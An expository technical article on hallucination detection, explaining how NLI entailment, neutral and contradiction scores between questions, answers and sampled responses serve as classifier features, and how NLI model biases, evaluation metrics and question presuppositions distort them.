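# Entailment, neutrality and contradiction scores between question, answer and sampled responses as features for hallucination classifiers

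## The detection problem and the method in outline

Large language models nearly always write fluently, but some of what they write is false. Researchers call these false statements hallucinations. A hallucination detector takes a question and a model's answer and scores how likely the answer is to be false. Some detectors use natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An NLI model compares the question with the answer, and several answers to the same question with each other. A classifier trained on the resulting NLI scores then produces the detector's final score.

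### What counts as a hallucination

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. Three attempts produced three dates, 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real birthday is in autumn. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out from other facts. The paper derives a lower limit on the resulting errors. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model with only that training should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The paper argues that later training does not fix the problem because most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", which makes guessing the better strategy.

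An answer can also fail by departing from a text it should follow. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) distinguishes unfaithful output, which is inconsistent with its source even if it happens to be true, from factual errors, which are false whatever the source. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, give the example of a document that places the 2024 Olympic Games on Mars. If a user asks where the Games took place according to the document, a model that answers "Paris" is right about the world but has still hallucinated, because the answer contradicts the source. In another example, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest Summer Games. That was false by the end of 2024, but Bang and colleagues do not count it as a hallucination because it agrees with what the model learned. They reserve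 the term for output that conflicts with the input or the training data.

Most builders of NLI-based detectors for question answering define a hallucination more simply, as an answer that is fluent but factually wrong. They label each answer by comparing it with a known correct one, so the outdated Tokyo answer counts as a hallucination. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) avoids the dispute over the definition by calling the same task "error detection". Refusals are neither correct answers nor hallucinations. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that compares 16 detectors on 17 datasets, gives them a separate label and leaves them out of the scoring.

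### Working from text alone

A summary can be checked against the original document, but a trivia question comes without one. A detector could search a database for evidence, but Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) point out in *SelfCheckGPT* that this can check a fact only against what the database contains. Reference-free detection means detecting hallucinations without a source document, a knowledge base or a correct answer at the time of use.

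The model's internals may be unavailable too. Li and colleagues sort detectors by the access they need. White-box detectors read hidden states, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. Grey-box detectors need only the probabilities the model gave to its tokens, and black-box detectors use only the text. Companies that sell access to a model over the internet usually don't share its hidden states. *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (2026) describes token probabilities as commonly available from commercial services, but Manakul and colleagues could not rely on getting them for ChatGPT in 2023.

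NLI scores require only text, so they work with any model. In tests by Li and colleagues, the best white-box detectors, which have access to the model's internals, usually beat the black-box ones. But this access did not guarantee a large advantage. On one small Llama model, the averages for the three groups of detectors were within a point of each other on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

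### Natural language inference

An NLI model reads a premise, which it takes as given, and a hypothesis, which it scores against the premise. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, defines the three possible labels. Entailment means that a reader can infer the hypothesis from the premise, contradiction means that a reader can infer its negation, and neutral covers every other case. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, collected 570,152 such pairs by showing people the caption of a photograph and asking for one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Their instructions used the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", with these hypotheses:

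- Entailment: "There are animals outdoors."
- Neutral: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- Contradiction: "The pets are sitting on a couch."

One statement entails another if a person who read the first would ordinarily conclude that the second is true, which is a looser standard than logical proof. Entailment also depends on direction. "Two dogs are in a field" entails "Animals are outdoors", but the reverse does not hold, because the animals might be cows.

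People do not always agree on the label. Bowman and colleagues gathered five judgements on each of about 57,000 pairs, and all five matched for 58% of the pairs. Agreement was weakest on neutral pairs, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.60, against 0.72 for entailment and 0.77 for contradiction. Some of the disagreement arises because it is unclear whether two sentences refer to the same thing. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same boat. Two answers to one question normally concern the same thing, but this may not be clear from the answers alone.

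The entailment, neutrality and contradiction labels describe how two texts relate, not whether either is true. For example, "The Games took place on Mars" entails "The Games did not take place on Earth", but both are false. Using NLI scores to detect factual errors therefore requires something else that connects the relation between the texts to the facts.

### The consistency assumption

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program that always picks the most probable token will normally get the same answer each time, but one that draws tokens at random according to their probabilities can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how much they differ. Sampled answers are several answers drawn this way from one model for the same question.

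Manakul and colleagues use two names to explain why the spread of the answers should be informative. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model is likely to put a high probability on "footballer", because Messi appears so often in the training data. After "John Smith is a", the probability is spread over many professions, so the choice is nearly random. Sampled answers should therefore agree when the model knows a fact, meaning only that it puts most of the probability on the right answer, and vary when it is guessing.

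Disagreement between the answers shows that some are wrong. Kalai has one birthday, so at least two of the three dates had to be wrong, and we can tell this without knowing the right one. But treating agreement as a sign of correctness relies on an assumption that only experiments can test, and it sometimes fails. Tan and colleagues drew 15 extra answers per question and divided the wrong answers into those that the model repeated every time and those that varied. Semantic entropy, which measures how widely the sampled answers spread over different meanings, separated the varying errors from correct answers well, but on repeated errors it did about as well as chance, and sometimes worse. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limitation, that disagreement carries no information once all the answers share one meaning.

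Variation between sampled responses can also be misleading. In *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2025) distinguish a model's lack of knowledge from uncertainty in the question itself, as when a prompt is vague or has several valid answers. A model asked to name a river in France may answer the Loire, the Rhône and the Seine in different samples, all of which are correct.

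### From question to verdict

The detector first samples *k* answers to the same question from the language model. Li and colleagues use five samples, and Manakul and colleagues use twenty. *HalluCounter* (Urlana, Kanumolu and colleagues, 2025), the method that uses the full set of scores, uses ten.

Next comes the NLI model. It takes the question as premise and each answer as hypothesis, and returns three scores for the pair. It also compares each answer with the other *k* − 1 answers, and the detector averages those results. Every answer then has six numbers attached to it, which together form its feature vector:

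- the question–answer entailment, neutral and contradiction scores (Q-R in HalluCounter, for query–response);
- the answer–answer entailment, neutral and contradiction scores (R-R, for response–response).

A classifier uses the six scores to mark each of the *k* answers as hallucinated or not, and a majority vote gives the verdict on the question. Developers train the classifier on the same scores for many answers they know to be right or wrong. The method therefore needs correct answers during training and is reference-free only in use.

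The three birthdays should produce high answer–answer contradiction scores, provided that the NLI model treats the dates as conflicting claims about one person. If contradiction was associated with error in the training examples, the classifier will flag all three. If DeepSeek-V3 had replied "1 January" every time, the answers would have entailed each other perfectly, and only the question–answer scores could have revealed the error.

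Sampling ten answers requires ten runs of the language model and up to 100 NLI comparisons, ten with the question and 90 between answers, counting both directions. Xia and colleagues note that an NLI comparison takes far less compute than a run of the language model, so the total compute depends mostly on the number of samples.

### How to measure a detector

Suppose a detector checks 100 answers, half of them hallucinated. It flags 80% of the hallucinated answers and 20% of the correct ones.

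| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 40 | 10 |
| Correct | 10 | 40 |

Precision is the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated, here 40 of 50. Recall is the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags, also 40 of 50. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of correct answers that the detector does not flag. All four measures equal 0.80 in this example, but only because the two classes are the same size.

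In practice, hallucinated and correct answers are rarely equally common. *BEACON* (2026) reports hallucination rates for Mistral-7B-Instruct from 29.7% on TriviaQA to 84.5% on SQuAD 2.0, where the model typically fails by inventing an answer to an unanswerable question. The next table uses the same detector and changes only the share of hallucinated answers. Its last column gives the F1 of a useless detector that flags every answer.

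| Share hallucinated | Precision | Recall | F1 | Balanced accuracy | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 80% | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Recall and balanced accuracy do not change with the share of hallucinated answers, because each rate they use is computed within one class. Precision rises with the share. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (Williams, 2020) gives the exact relation as precision = recall / (recall + *f* / *r*), where *f* is the false alarm rate and *r* is the number of hallucinated answers per correct one. F1 depends on precision, so it also changes with the share, and in the bottom row the useless detector has a higher F1 than the real one. Accuracy can hide the change in precision. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than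 the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives an example in which precision drops from 0.6 to 0.33 when the share of positives falls from a half to a quarter, while accuracy remains at 0.6.

These four measures require a threshold above which the detector flags an answer, while two others use only the ranking. AUC (in full AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a more suspect score than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing gives 0.5. Suppose four answers, ranked from most to least suspect, are hallucinated, correct, hallucinated and correct. Three of the four pairs of a hallucinated and a correct answer are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Average precision is the mean of the precision values at each hallucinated answer in the ranking, here 1/1 and 2/3, which gives 0.83. If each correct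 answer is joined by another correct answer with the same score, the AUC is still 0.75, but average precision falls to 0.75 because precision at the second hallucinated answer drops to 2/4.

*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) confirms that AUC has the same probabilistic meaning whatever the balance of the classes. In tests by Li and colleagues, the NLI version of SelfCheckGPT reached AUCs of 0.63 to 0.74 on question answering, depending on which of four models had written the answers.

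The average precision of random guessing equals the share of answers that are hallucinated, so the baseline varies between datasets. In the data of Manakul and colleagues, 73% of the sentences were false, so guessing scored 72.96 out of 100, and the 83.21 they obtained from token probabilities was a gain of about ten points. When positives are rare, average precision can be low even if AUC is high. *Metrics reloaded* (2022) simulates a classifier with an AUC of 0.95 and an average precision of 0.32.

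If a detector reaches a balanced accuracy of *b* at any threshold, the AUC of the same scores must also be at least 2*b* − 1. A balanced accuracy of 0.93 therefore requires an AUC of at least 0.86. Urlana and colleagues report a "balanced accuracy" of 0.93 with an AUC of about 0.74 for one of their test sets, so their "balanced accuracy" column makes more sense as average precision.

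## How an NLI model produces the three scores, and what distorts them

The same NLI model produces all six features, so a bias in that model can affect them all. Urlana et al. and Manakul et al. both use Microsoft's DeBERTa-v3-large language model, further trained on MNLI, a set of 433,000 labelled sentence pairs.

### From two texts to three logits

DeBERTa-v3-large serves here as a cross-encoder, meaning that it processes the premise and the hypothesis together. Many older NLI models computed a separate vector for each sentence and compared the two vectors afterwards. He, Gao and Chen (2021), in *DeBERTaV3*, describe the model and the classifier they put on top of it. A pair of texts goes through four steps:

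1. A tokenizer splits both texts into words and pieces of words and joins them into one sequence. One special token marks the start and another separates the premise from the hypothesis.
2. Each token becomes a vector of 1,024 numbers, which passes through 24 layers. In every layer, an operation called attention updates each vector using the others, so the vector for "couch" in the hypothesis can come to reflect "field" in the premise.
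3. A small classification layer turns the final vector of the start token into three numbers called logits, one per label. A logit can be any number, positive or negative.
4. A formula called softmax converts the logits into three probabilities that add up to 1.

The model first learns from 160 GB of ordinary text. A smaller network replaces some words with plausible alternatives, and the main model learns to identify the replacements. Fine-tuning then adjusts its weights on the MNLI pairs. The penalty for each pair is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the correct label, so the penalty is much larger for a confident mistake than for an uncertain one. He et al. report 91.8% accuracy on MNLI, compared with 86.6% for BERT-large, an earlier model of similar size.

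### What MNLI contains

Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, built MNLI to cover more kinds of English than the photo captions in SNLI, a dataset by Bowman and colleagues. They took premises from ten genres, including telephone conversations, government reports, travel guides and fiction. As with SNLI, paid annotators read each premise and wrote one sentence to fit each label, so a pair's label is the one its writer was told to fit.

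Four more people labelled each pair in the development and test sets, but not the 392,702 pairs in the training set. The majority agreed with the writer on 92.6% of the pairs they checked. If the training pairs are similar, about 7% of the labels the model learns from would not match a majority vote. Some pairs are hard to label. For example, most annotators thought that "I am a lacto-vegetarian" was neutral towards "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy", but one chose entailment.

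Five of the ten genres appear only in the development and test sets, to measure how well a model performs on unfamiliar text. DeBERTa-v3-large was as accurate on these (91.9%) as on the genres it was trained on. But annotators wrote the hypotheses for all ten genres in the same way, so a model that has learned their writing habits will score higher on the test set too. The hypotheses are also statements written on request, whereas a detector assesses a language model's answers to questions.

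### Softmax and the neutral class

Softmax raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total. With *ze*, *zn* and *zc* as the logits for entailment, neutral and contradiction, the probability of contradiction is

exp(*zc*) / (exp(*ze*) + exp(*zn*) + exp(*zc*)).

Suppose the logits are −1 for entailment, 4 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. The exponentials are about 0.37, 54.60 and 1, which add up to 55.97. Neutral therefore gets a probability of about 0.98 and contradiction about 0.02.

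SelfCheckGPT leaves out the neutral class and uses exp(*zc*) / (exp(*ze*) + exp(*zc*)). For the same pair, this gives 1/1.37, or about 0.73. This is the probability of contradiction if the pair is assumed not to be neutral, even though the model assigns almost all of the probability to neutral. The score depends only on the difference between *zc* and *ze*, so raising the neutral logit from 4 to 10 would leave it at 0.73.

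| Pair | Logits (entailment, neutral, contradiction) | Contradiction score, three classes | Contradiction score, neutral dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear contradiction | −3, −1, 4 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Clear entailment | 4, −1, −3 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Unrelated, leaning to contradiction | −1, 4, 0 | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| Unrelated, leaning to entailment | 0, 4, −1 | 0.01 | 0.27 |

The choice of formula hardly matters for clear pairs. When a pair is unrelated or vague, however, the two-class score depends on a small gap between the entailment and contradiction logits, which are both far below the neutral logit, and minor differences in wording might change that gap.

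A claim found in only one of many sampled passages is suspicious, but its three-class contradiction score would be near 0, as if every other passage had confirmed it. Dropping the neutral class will often put the score somewhere in the middle. This is a better argument for the two-class formula than its keeping the score between 0 and 1, which Manakul and colleagues note, because the three-class softmax does that too.

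The drawback appears when a detector averages the scores. Suppose 4 of 20 samples flatly contradict a sentence and the other 16 entail it, so its average contradiction score is about 0.20 with either formula. A second sentence is unrelated to all 20 samples and always gets logits of −1 for entailment, 4 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. With three classes it scores 0.02 and looks safer than the first sentence, but with the neutral class dropped it scores 0.73 and looks much worse.

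Some users of these models cannot choose between the two formulas. Potsawee's *DeBERTa-v3 (large) fine-tuned to Multi-NLI (MNLI)* was trained on all three labels, but its neutral output was then removed, so its two probabilities cannot show that a pair was neutral. *Can LLMs replace Neil deGrasse Tyson?* (Bajpai, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) also used only the entailment and contradiction logits, to check the explanations language models gave for their answers to difficult science questions. Two correct explanations can make different points, so neutral pairs were probably common there. HalluCounter keeps the neutral score as a separate feature, and its classifier learns how that score relates to hallucination.

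### Logits and probabilities as features

Urlana and colleagues give their classifier the raw logits, which contain information that softmax removes. Adding 5 to each logit in the worked example gives 4, 9 and 5 but leaves the three probabilities unchanged. A classifier could therefore use the logits, but not the probabilities, to distinguish a text pair with these new logits from the original pair.

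Probabilities also compress extreme values. If the contradiction logit in the first row of the table rose from 4 to 8, the probability would rise only from 0.992 to 0.9999. With ten sampled answers, each answer has nine comparisons, so a single comparison can change the average probability by at most one ninth, but there is no such limit on how much it can change the average logit. A classifier trained on probabilities will therefore not work properly on logits, or vice versa.

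The order of the scores varies between models. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, the page for *nli-deberta-v3-large* lists the outputs as contradiction, entailment and neutral. The code on the page for *DeBERTa-v3-base-mnli* lists them as entailment, neutral and contradiction. A fixed formula that assumes the wrong order will use the wrong scores. A trained classifier can use any order, as long as it is the same in training and in use.

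### Direction

Suppose a language model gives two answers, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867" and "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw". The first entails the second. When the second is the premise, the correct label is neutral because it does not give the year. The scores therefore depend on which answer is the premise, even though both answers are true and do not conflict.

If a detector always uses the answer it is checking as the hypothesis, a detailed answer tends to get neutral scores against brief ones, and a brief answer tends to get entailment scores. Using the checked answer as the premise reverses this. Manakul and colleagues use the sampled passage as the premise and the sentence under test as the hypothesis, which suits checking whether the sample supports the sentence. HalluCounter's averaging formula refers to the scores "between" two answers without specifying which is the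 premise, so someone who rebuilds the method could get different features.

In logic, if one statement contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first. But a cross-encoder may give different contradiction scores for the two orders, because swapping the texts changes its input. The MNLI pairs it trains on also have only one arrangement, with a line from an existing text as the premise and an annotator's sentence as the hypothesis.

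### Clues in the hypothesis alone

The annotators' habits make many labels predictable without the premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple word-based classifier on the hypotheses alone. It chose the right label for 67% of SNLI pairs and about 53% of MNLI pairs, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label.

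People who had to write a false sentence often used "no", "never" or "nothing". To write a sentence that was certain to be true, they replaced details with vaguer words such as "some" or "various". Neutral sentences tended to add a reason or purpose. One SNLI premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men, and the neutral hypothesis is that she is selling the sticks to help provide for her family.

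Full NLI models benefit from these clues too. Gururangan and colleagues split the MNLI test pairs into those their word-based classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of three NLI models scored 87.6% on the first group and 64.1% on the second. All three are much weaker than DeBERTa-v3-large, so its gap may differ in size, but it is trained on MNLI too.

Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, found the problem again using SNLI and ELECTRA-small, a newer but very small model. The paper gives two accuracies for the version that sees only the hypothesis, 57.7% and 45.8%. Only the lower figure is compatible with the other results. If the hypothesis-only model were right on 57.7% of the pairs and the final NLI model on 89.1%, the two would agree on at least 46.8%, but Mathew reports 45.0% agreement.

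To reduce reliance on clues, Mathew gave less weight in training to pairs whose labels the hypothesis-only model predicted confidently. A pair predicted with 0.9 confidence counted about 30% as much as one with 0.4 confidence. Agreement with the hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85% to 45.0%, close to the 45.8% that a perfect NLI model would show. Accuracy fell by only 0.2 points.

NLI data written by language models has the same problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers could predict the labels from the hypotheses alone. Classifiers trained on one language model's data did much better on data from other language models than on SNLI, which suggests that the models' hypotheses share patterns that differ from those in SNLI.

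In a detector, the answer under test is usually the hypothesis, so its wording can shift the scores regardless of the premise. "Nobody has climbed the mountain" and "The mountain is unclimbed" make the same claim, but only the first contains "nobody", a word that annotators typically used for contradictions.

### Word overlap

A premise often, but not always, entails a hypothesis that repeats its words. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted the MNLI training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. Of these pairs, 2,158 were labelled entailment and 261 were not. In 133 of the 261, the premise had a negation that the hypothesis lacked, such as "I don't care" followed by "I care". A model could get those 133 right by learning a separate rule about negation and still treat overlap as a sign of entailment.

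McCoy and colleagues built a dataset called HANS to test whether models had learned this shortcut. They generated 30,000 sentence pairs from templates. The shortcut gives the right label for half of the pairs and the wrong label for the other half. For instance, it fails on "The doctor was paid by the actor", which does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". They tested four models trained on MNLI, including BERT. All four were nearly always right where the shortcut worked, but where it failed their accuracy was mostly below 10%, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swapped the subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

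McCoy and colleagues attribute much of the failure to the training data, because the same BERT model does well on other tasks that require it to tell subjects from objects. Adding HANS-like examples to the training set reduced the errors. The experiment used BERT-base, which is much weaker than DeBERTa-v3-large, so the near-zero scores don't indicate how well current models perform. Still, short answers to the same question share most of their words, and the older models failed on pairs like "France beat Brazil" and "Brazil beat France".

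### Negation and numbers

Annotators often used negation to write false sentences, so a model can learn to treat "nobody" or "never" as evidence of contradiction. This gives the right label for "A person is sleeping" and "Nobody is sleeping", but not for "The room is empty" and "Nobody is in the room", where the correct label is entailment. Mathew's model still handled negation and numbers poorly after the retraining that reduced its reliance on other clues.

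Two papers from 2026 suggest that the difficulty with negation is not a basic limit of language models. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) reports that BERT-large and RoBERTa-large were almost always correct on two NLI datasets about negation after training on examples from the same datasets. This test is easier than most because its examples come from the same source as the training data, and a model trained only on MNLI has not been trained on such examples.

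*Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) examines the internal states of two general-purpose language models, Phi-4 Mini and Qwen3-8B, during NLI. The researchers used sentences with "did not" to identify a state linked to negation. The same state accounted for "never", "it is not the case that" and even "failed to", which contains no negative word. In Phi-4 Mini, this state was more stable across the wordings than the model's final answers, so a model can represent a negation internally and still give the wrong label. Neither model is a cross-encoder like DeBERTa, and it is not known whether the finding applies to cross-encoders.

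The annotators often wrote an entailed sentence by replacing an exact number with "some" or "at least three". Learning to associate such phrases with entailment doesn't teach a model that 1867 and 1876 are different years.

### Length

MNLI premises average 22 words and no hypothesis is longer than 70 words, but language models often give much longer answers. Urlana and colleagues observed that their NLI model often gave long answers high entailment and contradiction scores. They list this as a limitation of HalluCounter but give no figures for how large the effect is.

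Entailment and contradiction scores can rise together. As probabilities, they could do so only if neutral fell, but all three logits can rise at once. Softmax cancels a shift that is the same for all three logits, whereas a classifier trained on raw logits receives that shift as part of its input. Converting the logits to probabilities might therefore remove some of the effect of length, but it would not remove a shift that favoured one label.

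Gururangan and colleagues found that half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 tokens were neutral, while a similar share of those with five or fewer were entailed. The pattern was weaker in MNLI. A model that had learned this pattern would give long answers higher neutral scores. This differs from the effect that Urlana and colleagues describe, which therefore probably has another cause.

Using NLI to check summaries raises the same problem, because the premise is a whole document. *Revisiting text decomposition methods for NLI-based factuality scoring of summaries* (2022) notes that models trained on sentence pairs can do worse on longer texts. *SummaC* (2021) splits the document and the summary into sentences, scores every pair and combines the results. This method reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4%, five points above earlier methods.

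Splitting has a drawback, because a sentence such as "He won it twice" means little without the one before it. *Fast and Accurate Factual Inconsistency Detection Over Long Documents* (2023) reports that larger chunks of the premise worked better than single sentences, so the best length probably depends on the NLI model and the text. With very long inputs, the sample code for *DeBERTa-v3-base-mnli* cuts off whatever exceeds the model's maximum input length, so an error in the missing part cannot affect the scores.

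### Retraining entailment models for factual checking

Several groups have tried to fix these problems by changing the training data. *Improved Beam Search for Hallucination Mitigation in Abstractive Summarization* (Sridhar and Visser, 2022) describes an early attempt called FactCC. Its developers automatically introduced errors into correct summaries, for example by swapping names or negating sentences, and trained a model to recognise the altered versions. Sridhar and Visser say that FactCC does poorly on other datasets and finds only small errors like the ones it was trained on.

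*The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021), a survey, describes how Mishra and colleagues turned question-answering datasets into NLI pairs with long premises. A model trained on these pairs was significantly better at checking summaries. Developers now also commonly combine NLI data with fact-verification data, in which the premise is evidence for or against a claim.

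*FACTOID* (Rawte, Tonmoy and colleagues, 2025) proposes a new task called factual entailment. In its main example, the premise has Joe Biden saying that the United States will not send troops to fight in Ukraine, and the hypothesis attributes the statement to "U.S. President Barack Obama". In the paper's illustration, a standard entailment model gives neutral a score of 0.99, while the paper's own model gives "refute" 0.99 and marks the name as the error.

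The standard model's label is defensible under the usual definition. Two politicians can say the same thing, so Biden's statement does not rule out one by Obama. The pair becomes a contradiction only if both sentences describe the same event and the reader knows who was president at the time. Factual entailment therefore requires the model to make assumptions about what the sentences refer to and to use world knowledge, which goes beyond comparing two sentences more accurately.

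To train for this, Rawte and colleagues started from news-related text in which people had marked hallucinations. They replaced names, places, numbers and the people associated with a period, then had GPT-4 paraphrase the results. In one example, a company's 8% workforce cut became a 10% cut. After a human check, they discarded 20% of the pairs, including some in which the paraphrase had not changed the meaning. Their model learns to label the pair, mark the wrong words and name the type of error at the same time.

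The paper reports a 40% improvement in accuracy over standard entailment methods, but the dataset has about 1.94 million positive pairs and 230,000 negative ones. A model that called every pair positive would be right 89% of the time, so accuracy is a poor measure of how many errors the model catches. Errors about time were the hardest, at 66%. The training errors are also mostly swaps, like FactCC's, so it is unclear how well the model would handle other kinds of mistakes.

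Factual entailment also relies on documents retrieved from the web, so the method as published is not reference-free. A detector could use the retrained model to compare sampled answers instead, but if every sample named Obama, none would contradict the error.

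## Scoring the question against the answer

Only the question–answer scores among HalluCounter's six might reveal a mistake that appears in every sampled answer. These scores use the question as the premise, but a question contains no claim, so it is unclear what it could entail or contradict.

### A question has no truth value

An NLI model takes its premise as true, but a question such as "What is the capital of Australia?" is neither true nor false. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, point out that the NLI task is ill-defined when the hypothesis is a question. A question used as a premise raises a similar problem, although it may presuppose facts that an answer can agree with or contradict.

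An NLI model that followed the definitions perfectly would therefore label most answers neutral, whether they were right or wrong. Nothing in the question favours "Canberra", which is correct, over "Sydney", which is wrong. Similarly, a request for Adam Kalai's birthday contains no hint of the date, so 1 January fits it as well as a date in autumn.

NLI models do not follow the definitions perfectly. *PROPRES* (Asami and Sugawara, 2023) tested DeBERTa-v3-large trained on MNLI, the combination HalluCounter uses, on premises that included yes/no questions such as "Did the boy cut the tree again?" When the hypothesis was "The boy cut the tree again", the model chose neutral for 97.1% of the pairs. When it was "The boy did not cut the tree again", the model chose contradiction for 97.1%, although most people chose neutral. The paper attributes the difference to the word "not", which MNLI annotators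 often used in contradictions.

This tendency could penalise correct answers. Asked "Did Marie Curie win the Nobel Prize in literature?", a language model might correctly reply "Marie Curie did not win the Nobel Prize in literature". That reply would probably get a high contradiction score, while the false reply "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in literature" would get a high neutral score. The experiment used only template-generated yes/no questions and full-sentence hypotheses, so it doesn't show what scores a one-word answer to a "who" or "when" question would get.

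MNLI contains some questions, but they offer little guidance. Most of its question hypotheses are paired with question premises. Linguists say that one question entails another if every answer to the first also answers the second, but there is no matching definition to separate neutral from contradictory questions. In one example from Jiang and de Marneffe, 100 people compared "Where is art?" with "What is the place of virtue?", and 59 chose neutral while 40 chose contradiction.

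### Relevance and form

Urlana and colleagues say they use the question–answer scores to find out whether a response is relevant to the question. This could help catch some bad answers, such as the "Okay." that one language model gave to a quiz clue in their data. But "Sydney" is just as relevant to the question about Australia as "Canberra", and most hallucinations are likewise wrong but on topic.

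NLI also has no label for irrelevance. The neutral label covers both a plausible guess about the situation in the premise and an unrelated sentence. The logits might still differ between the two cases, but MNLI training does not reward the model for separating them.

The form of an answer can also affect its scores. When Urlana and colleagues asked "What is the innermost layer of the sun called?", the sampled answers included "Core.", "The core." and "The innermost layer of the sun is called the core." All three are correct, but the last repeats most of the question, and NLI models can treat shared words as a sign of entailment. HalluCounter wrongly marked this question as hallucinated. The paper lists the case as a pipeline failure but doesn't identify which part caused it, so it is unclear whether the question–answer scores were responsible.

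The scores might also contain a little factual information. DeBERTa was pretrained on ordinary text, in which "Canberra" must have appeared near "capital of Australia" many times, and this could influence the logits. But such information would come from pretraining rather than from the relation between the two texts, and it would be least reliable for obscure facts, where language models' answers most need checking.

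### When the question takes something for granted

A presupposition is something a speaker takes for granted in using a sentence. Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues (2020), in *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?*, give the example "Did Jo's cat yawn?", which presupposes that Jo has a cat. The reply "Jo doesn't have a cat" contradicts that presupposition, so an answer can contradict a question in this way.

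Jeretič and colleagues tested whether BERT, trained on MNLI, recognises what a question presupposes. They counted only cases in which the model had recognised the presupposition in a plain statement and had also recognised that a question does not entail the corresponding statement. In these cases, BERT labelled the presupposition as entailed at least 80% of the time and its denial as contradicted more than 90% of the time. BERT is very unlikely to have learned this directly from MNLI, since at least two of three experts agreed on a presupposition in only eight of the 200 MNLI pairs they examined.

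*NOPE* (2021), however, reports that for two types of presupposition, NLI models were almost perfect on the template sentences of Jeretič and colleagues but did worse on naturally occurring examples. Asami and Sugawara found that people usually took "Did all nine actors that left sleep?" to imply that exactly nine actors left, while DeBERTa-v3-large predicted this kind of implication only about half the time for sentences of this type.

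People also disagree about these labels. In another pair from Jiang and de Marneffe, the premise is "What changed?" and the hypothesis is "Nothing changed." Of 100 people, 76 chose neutral, 20 contradiction and 4 entailment. Presumably those who chose neutral thought that a question can't establish what happened, while those who chose contradiction noticed that this one presupposes a change. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues that NLI models should represent such competing interpretations instead of treating the disagreement as noise.

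Suppose someone asks "When did Marie Curie win the Nobel Prize in literature?" The correct answer is that she never won it. This contradicts the question's presupposition and contains the word "never", so its contradiction score is likely to be high. The hallucinated answer "In 1911" accepts the false presupposition, so it contains nothing for the NLI model to score as a contradiction. A classifier that had learned to associate contradiction with hallucination would tend toward the wrong label for both answers.

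### Quiz clues

About half of HalluCounter's test sets use clues from *Jeopardy!*, an American quiz show in which contestants name what a clue describes. A clue contains more information about its answer than most questions do. One clue describes a type of machine for sending and receiving letters or photos by telephone. The correct answer is a fax, but most of the sampled answers were "Modem."

In principle, the NLI model could use the clue to score "fax" higher, but only if it had learned what both machines do. The single word "Modem." also makes no claim until it is combined with the clue. HalluCounter wrongly accepted the answers. A longer answer might conflict with a clue more openly. For example, if the clue described a scientist with two Nobel Prizes, the answer "Albert Einstein, who won one Nobel Prize" would contradict it even without outside knowledge.

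Another clue, "I didn't kill my wife!", is a line from the film *The Fugitive*, and the correct answer is the film's title. Unlike a question, this clue makes a claim, but the claim is not about the film, so neither entailment nor contradiction would indicate whether a title is correct.

### Turning the question and answer into a statement

Short answers get much of their meaning from the question. Sato, Akama and colleagues (2022), in *N-best Response-based Analysis of Contradiction-awareness in Neural Response Generation Models*, used this to test chatbots. In one conversation, the chatbot has supposedly said that it is in North Carolina, and the user asks "Aren't you in South Carolina?" The reply "Yes" contradicts the earlier statement but not the question. To judge the replies, they trained a separate classifier to decide whether each one meant yes or no.

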